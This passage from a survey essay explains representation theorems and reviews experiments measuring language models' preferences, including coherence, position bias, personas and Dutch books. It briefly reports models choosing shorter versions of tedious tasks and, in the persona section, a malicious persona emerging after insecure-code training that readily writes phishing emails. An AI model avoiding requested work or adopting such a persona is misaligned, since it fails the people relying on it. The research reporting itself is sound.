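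Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's complete preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility over some set of states and outcomes. The proof constructs the states, so the observer doesn't have to supply them. Each state can be a full record of which basic tests are true and which are false, excluding records that contradict the agent's theory. If preferences satisfy a stronger form of cancellation, we can also represent agents that can't compare some options, using several probability or utility functions instead of one.

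However, the credences are rarely unique. Suppose there is one test, t, and the agent ranks its options from best to worst as a, "if t then a else b", "if t then b else a", and b. Any credence in t above 0.5, combined with any utilities that place a above b, fits this ranking.

So far, the agent's theory can omit facts about the world but must include the laws of logic. Blume and colleagues then drop this requirement. They restrict the agent to a finite list of tests and let each test be true or false in a state independently of the others. A statement can then be true in a state where a logically equivalent statement is false. Their theorems still hold, and an observer can restore some logic by adding rules, such as one that prevents t and not-t from both being true.

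### Options that leave details open

In these programs the conditions are descriptions, but the basic choices are only labels. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the basic choices too, in the form do(φ), which means making the statement φ true. For example, a policymaker might compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing. The description leaves open whether businesses will close or jobs will disappear, and she has to fill in such details before she can evaluate the choice.

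A *selection function* represents what an agent thinks would happen if a statement were true. Given the current state and a statement, it picks one state in which the statement is true, intuitively the one closest to the current state. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced these functions to interpret claims about what would happen if things were different. Two policymakers with the same credences and utilities might disagree about the minimum wage because they have different selection functions. Similarly, a language model might choose "leave the code alone" over "make the failing test pass" either because it assigns low utility to passing tests or because its selection function picks a state in which the repair breaks something else.

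Preferences between vague and precise options reveal the selection function. Let X and Y be two complete descriptions of how things might be. If the agent, in its current situation, is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X), then X counts as at least as close to that situation as Y. Besides cancellation, the theorem needs three axioms:

- Making a statement true when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
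- In any fully described situation, a vague option is as good as one of the more precise options it covers, and remains so if we narrow it without excluding that option.
- Closeness is transitive.

If an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy these axioms, we can represent the agent as using a selection function to fill in the details of each option and then maximising expected utility.

The theorem barely constrains the agent's beliefs. Each resulting state in the construction includes a record of the situation it came from, so its utility can depend on that situation. We can therefore choose nearly any credences and adjust the utilities to compensate. For example, if the agent's preferences are consistent with a credence and a utility whose product is 6, the credence could be 0.5 and the utility 12, or the credence 0.75 and the utility 8.

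*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then phoning a friend if it is open. Bjorndahl and Halpern point out that cancellation here makes the agent treat logically equivalent statements alike. Their earlier paper suggested that someone might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15" and "every business owner must pay at least $15". The axioms permit this only if the observer enters the two sentences as separate basic statements, which propositional logic doesn't connect.

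### Implications an agent does not see

When a theory allows agents to miss implications, we need a way to find out which ones a particular agent misses, and economists have shown that we can learn this from her bets. If she thinks that P implies Q, she should see no value in extending a bet on Q so that it also pays if P is true, because she thinks the bet already pays in those cases. An observer can therefore work out which implications she perceives from which bets she values equally, and compare them with the real ones.

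As long as her preferences are transitive and she considers each option as good as itself, there is a set of states such that she perceives that P implies Q if and only if no state in the set makes P true and Q false. If she distinguishes only finitely many statements, there is a smallest such set and a largest one. The smallest contains the possibilities we need to explain her choices, and the largest contains every possibility consistent with them. These results don't require her to maximise expected utility, and they don't assign credences to the states.

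The states also help us distinguish illogical reasoning from logical reasoning with unusual premises. An agent understands "and" if "P and Q" is true in exactly the states where P and Q are both true. Similar conditions apply to "or" and "not", and we can test them if the agent has enough statements available to express the distinctions it draws. An agent that meets all three conditions handles logic correctly, but it may still disagree with the observer about what implies what.

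A version of a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa illustrates the difference. A hidden colour is red or blue with even odds. The subject sees a signal that is right two thirds of the time, then votes for a colour along with two computers that know the answer. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. The subject wins $20 if the majority is right. Since the subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the colour is blue, voting blue is never worse than voting red. After 40 rounds, 80% of subjects still had not adopted the strategy of always voting blue. We can represent them as perfectly consistent people who haven't realised that "my vote decides the result" implies "the colour is blue".

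### One gamble under two descriptions

The theorems in this section concern agents in general, but we can apply them to an imaginary language model. It is uncertain whether a spare part will arrive today, whether the engineer is free and whether an old pump will restart. In separate prompts, the model chooses between a sure $60 and a gamble that pays $100 on one of these conditions and nothing otherwise:

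- **Condition 1:** the part arrives and the engineer is free, or the pump restarts.
- **Condition 2:** it is not the case that either the part doesn't arrive and the pump doesn't restart, or the engineer isn't free and the pump doesn't restart.

The conditions are logically equivalent. If the pump restarts, both are true, and if it doesn't, both are true only if the part arrives and the engineer is free. Suppose the model reliably takes the gamble under Condition 1 and the $60 under Condition 2.

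For Savage and Neth, this is a single gamble, so it can't be both better and worse than $60. Elliott's theorem can assign the two conditions different credences, as long as the model doesn't treat them as equivalent.

The programs of Blume and colleagues lead to the same conclusion as Savage if the model's states must obey logic, but if the states don't have to, the following representation is one of many that fit.

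| State | Credence | Gamble on Condition 1 | Gamble on Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions true | 0.5 | $100 | $100 |
| Only Condition 1 true | 0.2 | $100 | $0 |
| Both conditions false | 0.3 | $0 | $0 |

If the utilities of $0, $60 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1, the gamble is worth 0.7 under Condition 1 and 0.5 under Condition 2, so both choices maximise expected utility. Blume and colleagues propose measuring a framing effect by the credence in states where equivalent descriptions differ in truth value, which is 0.2 here.

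If we treat every wording as a separate test, no framing effect can count against expected utility. Redescribing outcomes to excuse the Allais choices has the same problem. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense for such a representation only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

Bjorndahl and Halpern's axioms rule out the model's choices unless we treat the two conditions as separate basic statements, which would hide the structure that makes them equivalent. The approach based on perceived implication is more useful for diagnosing the error. The equivalence depends only on the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so an unusual background theory can't explain why the model treats the conditions differently. The model must be mishandling at least one of these words, and bets on simpler conditions could show which. If the descriptions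 had been "34 of 100 patients are alive" and "66 of 100 patients are dead", the model might have made no logical error and only lacked the premise that connects them.

The table compares the relaxed theorems.

| Theorem | Gives up | Keeps | Identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott | Most of coherence; recognition of every implication | Expected utility for two-prize gambles | Exact credences; utilities except for zero and unit |
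| Neth | Expected utility; most comparisons between options | Coherent credences; infinitely many states | Exact credences; no utilities |
| Blume and colleagues | States and outcomes fixed in advance; optionally, the laws of logic | Cancellation; expected utility | Some states, credences and utilities that fit, usually far from unique |
| Bjorndahl and Halpern | Fully specified options | Cancellation; expected utility; equal treatment of logically equivalent statements | How the agent fills in vague options, apart from ties; almost nothing about credences |
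| Perceived implication | Expected utility; the laws of logic | Transitive preferences | Which implications the agent perceives; the range of state spaces that fit |

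## What counts as a language model's preference

All these theorems take the agent's preferences as given. A language model only produces text, so anyone applying a theorem to it must first decide which outputs reveal a preference and whose preference it is.

### Ways of eliciting preferences

The simplest way to elicit a preference is to make the model choose between two descriptions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presents two observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B". Another version lets the model reason before it answers.

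The same prompt may produce the other letter next time, so experimenters often repeat the question. The data for *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cover every pair of 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair, or 102,960 queries in all. Ten answers are still a small sample, because a model with no preference would split them 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The procedure in *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses fewer queries by concentrating on pairs that have been compared few times and whose estimated utilities are close.

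With an open-weight model, an experimenter can read the probability of each letter without sampling. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models, adding up the tokens that amount to the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it. For five commercial models, they relied mostly on repeated answers. Reading the probabilities works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster compare the immediate answers they measured to fast, intuitive thinking in people.

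In all these methods, nothing happens to the model as a result of its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models perform whichever task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. They generally chose the short version more often for tedious work than for creative work, even when the tedious and creative tasks required equally long outputs. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all favoured questions that the researchers had constructed from what models write when they can write anything they like.

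Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained models to avoid tedious work, since customers want it done. This makes it harder to dismiss the models' choices to avoid such work as answers that training rewarded. But people dislike tedium too, and a model could have picked up the pattern from human text. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training.

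### Random utility and the logit rule

When answers vary from run to run, we need a substitute for the strict preference and indifference of the theorems. In a *random utility* model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes with every choice, and the agent picks the option with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a certain standard distribution, the result is the *logit rule*:

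P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

Under the logit rule, the amount of noise sets the unit of utility, and the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two utilities. Suppose a model's utilities for editing an essay, fixing a program and writing a poem are 0, 1 and 3. It will choose the program over the essay 73% of the time, the poem over the program 88% of the time, and the poem over the essay 95% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third because the odds multiply. Odds of 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1 give odds of about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. If the first two percentages held but the model chose the poem over the essay only 80% of the time, the logit rule would not describe its choices correctly.

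A probability above one half counts as strict preference, and a probability of exactly one half counts as indifference. A larger difference in utility moves the probability further from one half, so we can compare utility differences using the probabilities alone, whereas Ramsey needed gambles to do this.

The method infers the size of utility differences entirely from noise in the model's choices. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the label with the higher score, so its choices show only the order of its preferences. The method also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. If comparing a poem with a program is harder for a model than comparing two poems, its less consistent choices will look like a small difference in utility. *Utility Engineering* and *How AI Systems Think About Education* relax this assumption with a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a normally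 distributed utility with its own mean and variance. Utilities measured from noise may still differ from those measured from gambles.

### From token probabilities to attitudes to risk

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities has exactly the form of the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the score of each label as its utility and the temperature as the scale of the noise. This equivalence is mathematical, so it would hold even for an untrained network that produced gibberish. Within a single prompt, the scores also rank the labels transitively, whatever the labels stand for. Experiments need to test whether a portfolio keeps its value when it appears under another label or beside other portfolios.

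Buchanan and Foster ran six tests on 12 models, scoring each from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What the test checks | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much probability goes to the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two labels for the same portfolio are equally probable | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for every model |
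| Transitivity | Whether choices from three separate pairs form a ranking | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | Whether a portfolio that gradually improves from worse to better than another passes through a point of indifference | 1 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether adding a plainly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

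For example, a model that answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time when both labels refer to the same portfolio scores 1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2 for reflexivity.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. A second number, κ, converts differences in V into differences in score. The estimates of β were positive for all 12 models and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. In the open-weight models, the formula accounted for 89 to 98% of the variation in score differences.

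We can apply these estimates to the earlier choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. The second portfolio's utility is higher by 7 − 419β, which is positive for every model in the study. For Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.0033 and a κ of 0.632, this difference multiplied by κ is about 3.5, so the model should choose the second portfolio 97% of the time if position has no effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a β of 0.0091 and a κ of 0.039, the product is 0.12 and the probability is 53%. Both models rank the portfolios the same way, but someone who saw only ten of Llama's answers would probably conclude that it was indifferent.

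### Position, wording and refusals

The low reflexivity scores show how strongly some models favour a label or position when the options are otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues found the same problem, and in six of their 20 models the bias was strong enough to make the model pick one position about 76% of the time or more when two questions were equally attractive.

The usual remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by 3 in one order and by −1 in the other. Half the difference between these numbers is 2, which reflects the options themselves, and the remaining 1 reflects position. The correction works only if position has the same effect in both orders.

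Swapping the options also shows when a model chooses by position alone, because it then picks the same slot both times. Seven open-weight models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. They did it in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. This position bias is a serious problem for Ramsey's method, which depends on finding options between which the agent is indifferent. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason before answering, the bias grew in all four and switched direction in one.

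Changing a prompt's wording or layout can also change the estimated utilities. Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in three ways. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.00015 with a compact layout, which made it almost indifferent to risk. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. We can reasonably speak of Gemma's attitude to risk in this task, but an average for Llama might not describe its choices under any of the prompts.

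Some models refuse to make difficult moral choices, or say they are picking at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, allow for this by assuming the model tosses a fair coin with some probability and otherwise follows the logit rule. If it tosses a coin 40% of the time and otherwise picks A 95% of the time, it picks A in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77% of cases. Someone who ignored the coin tosses would infer a utility difference of 1.2 instead of 2.9.

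A forced choice can also hide gaps in a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures whether the model replies with a permitted label, so a model that answered "A" to everything would get a perfect score. Conversely, Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to other tokens, but some of these may have been formatting symbols rather than signs of indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of the two actions in a moral dilemma. It leaves these answers out of its rankings and reports separately how often models give them.

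Offering such answers helps only if models use them when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt supplied a set of preferences that left some options incomparable. Two models almost never answered that these comparisons couldn't be decided, although they answered correctly whenever the preferences determined the answer. A model that overlooks gaps in preferences stated in the prompt may well overlook gaps in its own.

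### What a tie can mean

If a model chooses X over Y in 500 of 1,000 runs, with each option listed first equally often, it may be indifferent between them, unable to compare them, or answering at random without considering either.

The classic test for indifference is to improve X slightly, since an indifferent agent should then prefer X. When choices are noisy, the effect of a slight improvement is hard to detect. If the improvement adds 0.1 to the utility of X, the logit rule predicts that the model will choose X 52.5% of the time. A standard statistical test would need about 3,100 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%.

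A larger improvement works better if we know how much the model values it. Under the logit rule, a bonus is worth 2 units of utility if the model chooses X with the bonus over plain X 88% of the time. If X and Y are equally good, the model should also choose X with the bonus over Y 88% of the time. If it still chooses Y in half the runs, no utilities fit its choices under that rule. The model then resembles the person who is still undecided between two careers after one employer adds $100 to the salary.

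However, a model that picks at random whenever a comparison is difficult would produce the same result, as would one that strongly prefers X in half its runs and Y in the other half. We could test whether each run has a settled preference by asking further questions in the same conversation, but the model would see its earlier answers and might stick to them just to be consistent. If each run does have a settled preference, it is no longer obvious that all the runs belong to one agent.

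### Which entity has the preference

Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the network itself, the network with a particular *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), or the network with an entire conversation. The same question arises for preferences. If a model is cautious under one system prompt and reckless under another, the network has inconsistent preferences only if it is a single agent. We could instead regard it as a platform that runs several agents, each with consistent preferences.

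In a comment on an essay by pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for a single set belonging to the model as a whole. On his view, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of an agent's behaviour, much as tectonic plates exist because they are part of the best theory of geology.

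Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, approach the question by looking at how the networks work. They first defend the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Jonathan Birch had objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes along internal information from earlier words. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model takes over halfway through a conversation, it must build its own internal representations from the transcript, so Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds, while Chalmers would count one, which he calls a thread.

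They then consider *personas*, which they define as stable profiles of behaviour that we can interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it act maliciously in unrelated situations, which suggests that the network already contained a malicious persona. In related work, Beckmann, Butlin and Oscar Gilg found an internal signal that tracks how much a model likes a task. The signal for writing a phishing email is weak when the model acts as its usual assistant and strong when it adopts an evil persona.

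This leads to two further views. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active within a conversation. On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the network mechanisms that produce a given persona, and the same mind is present in every conversation where that persona appears. The views therefore differ on which choices a single set of utilities should explain.

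| Agent | Choices that should fit together | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All choices, under any prompt | Behaviour varies too much between contexts |
| Virtual instance | All choices in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Instance-persona | Choices in one conversation while one persona is active | A new mind begins with access to another's memories |
| Model-persona | Choices under one persona in any conversation | No memories connect the conversations |

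Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the last three. They compare a conversation that changes persona to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people would say Gage survived as the same person, which favours the virtual-instance view. But persona-based views have the advantage of picking out agents with coherent values. The model-persona view requires clear boundaries between personas, and the evidence for these is still partial.

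In experiments, researchers usually ask each question in a new conversation. If each conversation is a separate agent, each agent makes only one choice, but a representation theorem requires many choices from the same agent. One could reply that preferences are dispositions, and that we can test an agent's dispositions by putting different questions to duplicates of it. Conversations that open with the same prompt are duplicates until the questions differ. This reply fails if the question affects which persona answers it.

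Goldstein also co-authored Wang's study, which fits a single set of scores to each model's choices across many separate trials. If each conversation is an agent, these scores describe how a population of short-lived agents tends to choose. The model-persona view allows a simpler reading, in which the scores belong to the assistant persona present in every trial.

### Pooling two coherent personas

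Treating several agents as one can make coherent preferences look incoherent. Suppose a model adopts a bold persona in 40% of conversations and a cautious one in 60%. The bold persona always chooses shares over a mixed fund, and the mixed fund over bonds. The cautious persona has utilities of 0 for shares, 1 for the mixed fund and 2 for bonds, and chooses according to the logit rule.

| Choice | Bold persona | Cautious persona | All conversations |
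|---|---|---|---|
| Shares over mixed fund | 100% | 27% | 56% |
| Mixed fund over bonds | 100% | 27% | 56% |
| Bonds over shares | 0% | 88% | 53% |

Each persona has a transitive ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle. The bold persona contributes the same 40 percentage points to every comparison. The cautious persona chooses inconsistently in the two comparisons with smaller differences, so it loses both, but it chooses consistently enough between bonds and shares to win that one. Without noise in either persona's choices, the cautious persona would win every comparison and there would be no cycle.

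Pooling can also produce an average that describes neither persona. Suppose both are free of noise, have opposite rankings and appear equally often. Every comparison is then a tie, so a single set of utilities would represent the model as indifferent between all three investments. Those utilities would predict that the model would choose the mixed fund a third of the time if offered all three at once. But the model would never choose it, because neither persona ranks it first.

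Chawla and colleagues looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items, with four wordings, both orders and random labels. One task asked which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted choices between unseen pairs better than one with a single ranking, especially in this task. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices in this task, and it favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The human data required three rankings, and the one with the most weight (59%) resembled Gemma's.

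Chawla and colleagues' case against a single noisy ranking is weakened by their test's assumption that the noise is the same for every option. If some options are noisier than others, as the Thurstonian model allows, a single ranking can fail the test, although it still can't produce a true majority cycle. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, they estimated 4.89 rankings in the sacrifice task, close to the maximum of five, and their method was less reliable at five in tests on simulated data.

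Even a genuine mixture of rankings may not come from personas with different values. Chawla and colleagues found multiple rankings when they asked models which of two American cities had more people. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% placed Denver third, while the ranking with the most weight placed it forty-first. Denver is nineteenth, and the most natural explanation is that the model is confused about Denver.

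## How well language models' choices fit the axioms

Most experiments on the axioms pool a model's answers from many conversations and treat them as the choices of a single agent. *Utility Engineering*, to which several later studies respond, asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers compared models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

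The higher-scoring models made more lopsided choices, and those choices changed less when a question was framed differently. The researchers interpret this decisiveness as a sign of completeness but acknowledge that decisive choices could be arranged at random.

### Cycles

To test transitivity, the researchers drew three outcomes at random and estimated how likely a model's choices among them were to form a cycle. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of such triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. A single set of utilities also predicted a model's choices more accurately when the model was larger.

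How impressive a low rate of cycles is depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Suppose a model follows the logit rule and answers each question once. If its utilities for three outcomes are 0, 3 and 6, its choices form a cycle 0.4% of the time. If they are 0, 0.5 and 1, its choices form a cycle 21% of the time, although the noise is the same. Three outcomes drawn from a list that includes both parrots and property law will often be far apart in utility, so a low rate of cycles doesn't show that the model can rank similar outcomes consistently.

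Other researchers have found orderly rankings too. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities and of animals of different species. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each model and topic, 28 in all, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The worst of the 28 predicted 88.9%. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that five frontier models had highly consistent preferences across two independent elicitation methods.

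### Improving an option

*Incoherent Values?* describes a harder test. The researchers took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by changing one relevant feature. An outcome about religious freedom, for instance, might range from a ban on worship to full legal protection. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.

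If a model prefers version 5 of an outcome to version 4, version 5 should win against any unrelated outcome at least as often as version 4 does. Across 16 model configurations, the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. The models could still rank the versions, choosing the better one in 97.3% of direct comparisons. A model's preferences are cyclic if it prefers version 4 to an unrelated outcome, that outcome to version 5, and version 5 to version 4.

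The 59.5% pass rate may be consistent with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because the new test is very strict. Each sequence has six steps and fails if there is a dip at any of them. If dips were independent, a dip in about 8% of steps would produce this pass rate.

Many dips don't violate transitivity either. If the win rate falls from 84% to 77%, the language model still usually prefers both versions to the unrelated outcome. The logit rule rules out such a fall, but the Thurstonian model allows it because its noise is unequal. For example, a utility advantage of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, while an advantage of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 77%.

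However, a model can pass without responding to the improvements, since a flat sequence never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend (58%). Its preference for better versions often made little difference when it compared them with something else.

The researchers found no sign that larger models were more coherent. They also report that reasoning before answering improves coherence, which was clear in the GPT-5.4 family but not in every model.

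| Model | Sequences without a dip, no reasoning | Sequences without a dip, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The share of sequences with no dips also varied by topic. Among models that reasoned, it was 89% for life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. A model may therefore have usable utilities on one subject but not another.

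### Gambles with stated odds

A transitive ranking of outcomes doesn't show how a model handles risk, so *Utility Engineering* also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The paper estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two numbers were closer in larger models. The method didn't guarantee that they would be close, because it infers the size of utility differences from noise in the choices.

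The researchers found a similar pattern when they described uncertain events without stating odds. For example, a model's utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for victories by individual Democrats. This suggests that models weigh outcomes by probabilities they supply themselves, as Savage's theory requires.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Each model's score was the proportion of its decisions that complied with the axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher, and Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

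Some of the tests gave the model an explicit goal, which limits what we can infer from a high score. If a prompt tells a model to make as much money as possible, every choice between lotteries has a correct answer, and a model that calculates expected payoffs will automatically satisfy independence and continuity. Its answers show that it can do arithmetic and follow instructions, but reveal little about how much it values money itself.

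Reasoning models maximised expected gains even without being told to. Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. Its choices implied that it took the stated probabilities at face value and valued every dollar about equally. But Buchanan and Foster found some risk aversion in all 12 of their models. Qwen3's attitude to risk was also easy to change, since a prompt telling it to feel fear made it reject nearly every gamble.

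Qwen3 departed from expected utility when the odds were unknown, strongly favouring a 50% chance of winning over an unknown chance. People often do the same, and economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. It violates Savage's axioms only if the model prefers the known chance both when betting on an event and when betting against it. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A model that prefers betting on a fair coin to betting on red may just have a credence in red below 0.5. If it also prefers the coin to black, its credence in black must be below 0.5 too, so the two credences can't add up to 1. Elliott's theorem also excludes this pattern, provided the model treats "black" as equivalent to "not red".

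### Dutch books

*Dutch Books for Language Models* measures incoherence by how much a bettor could be certain of winning from a model's stated probabilities. The bettor treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In one case, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns.

| Event | Model's probability | Bettor's action |
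|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a ticket for $0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a ticket for $0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a ticket for $0.8167 |

The bettor receives $0.8167 for the ticket sold and pays $0.7833 for the two bought. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the two tickets bought pays $1, which covers the ticket sold. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays. The bettor keeps 3.3 cents either way, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked on the three tickets.

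The largest guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. Raising each of the first two forecasts by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three coherent, and no smaller changes would be enough.

Across 15 models, the average profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

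Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. A user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70% had the largest effect, but even a mention of having had coffee that morning made a significant difference. Some relevant information, namely the company's name and a news headline, also made the forecasts less coherent, but a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made them more coherent.

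No model in this experiment accepted any bets, so the results don't show that a model would choose the losing bets if someone offered them.

### Goldstein's impossibility argument

According to Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, incoherence is built into any system that works by predicting the next word. He considers a model that answers each question in a separate conversation, either by giving the answer with the highest token probability or by sampling from the probabilities. He also makes two assumptions about the probabilities themselves:

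- **Semantic coherence:** they reflect what sentences mean, so that "yes" is as likely in reply to "Is A true?" as "no" is in reply to "Is A not true?"
- **Uncertainty:** they are spread over several answers, even for questions about how likely something is or which option the model prefers.

In his main example, A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its token probability among three hypotheses about how likely each is.

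| | Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The model's most likely answers about A and about B come from hypothesis 1. The other two hypotheses give the same answer about "A or B", so that answer is more likely than hypothesis 1's. If the model uses its most likely answers as prices for bets that pay $100, it will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. A rational person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages of the three hypotheses' answers, which are coherent.

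Goldstein constructs a similar example for preferences. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives its most likely answer and starts with B, it will pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that takes an agent's money and leaves it with the item it started with.

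These examples are valid, but Goldstein also claims that a model will have cyclic preferences whenever it spreads its probability over enough rankings. The logit rule is a counterexample. With utilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, each of the six possible rankings has a probability between 14% and 19%, so the model is about as uncertain as it could be. Its most likely answer to each question is still the option with higher utility, so there is no cycle. A cycle requires a particular pattern of rankings, and experiments are needed to find out how common that pattern is. In *Utility Engineering*, it seems to have been rare for the largest models.

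A model that samples its answers will sometimes produce a cycle of preferences even under the logit rule. Whether this counts against stable utilities depends on whether we require every choice to fit them or allow for noise. Goldstein leaves open whether we could interpret models as choosing options with probabilities that grow with their expected value. The formula that turns token scores into probabilities already has this form. This weakens his claim that probability cannot have the structure of expected value, because the scores can serve as values even though the probabilities can't.

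The uncertainty premise is also doubtful for current models. Goldstein supports it by arguing that training to predict varied text discourages extreme probabilities. But a model that reasons before answering can calculate an average and then put almost all its probability on that one number. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its stock forecasts exactly, so it likely concentrated its probability on one answer to most questions. Its forecasts were still incoherent, and Goldstein's mechanism can't be the main reason, because it requires the most likely hypothesis to have a probability below one half.

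Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid both problems within a single conversation, because it can take its earlier answers into account. This fits his view that each conversation is its own agent. GPT-OSS-120B avoided most incoherence when it answered all the stock questions together.

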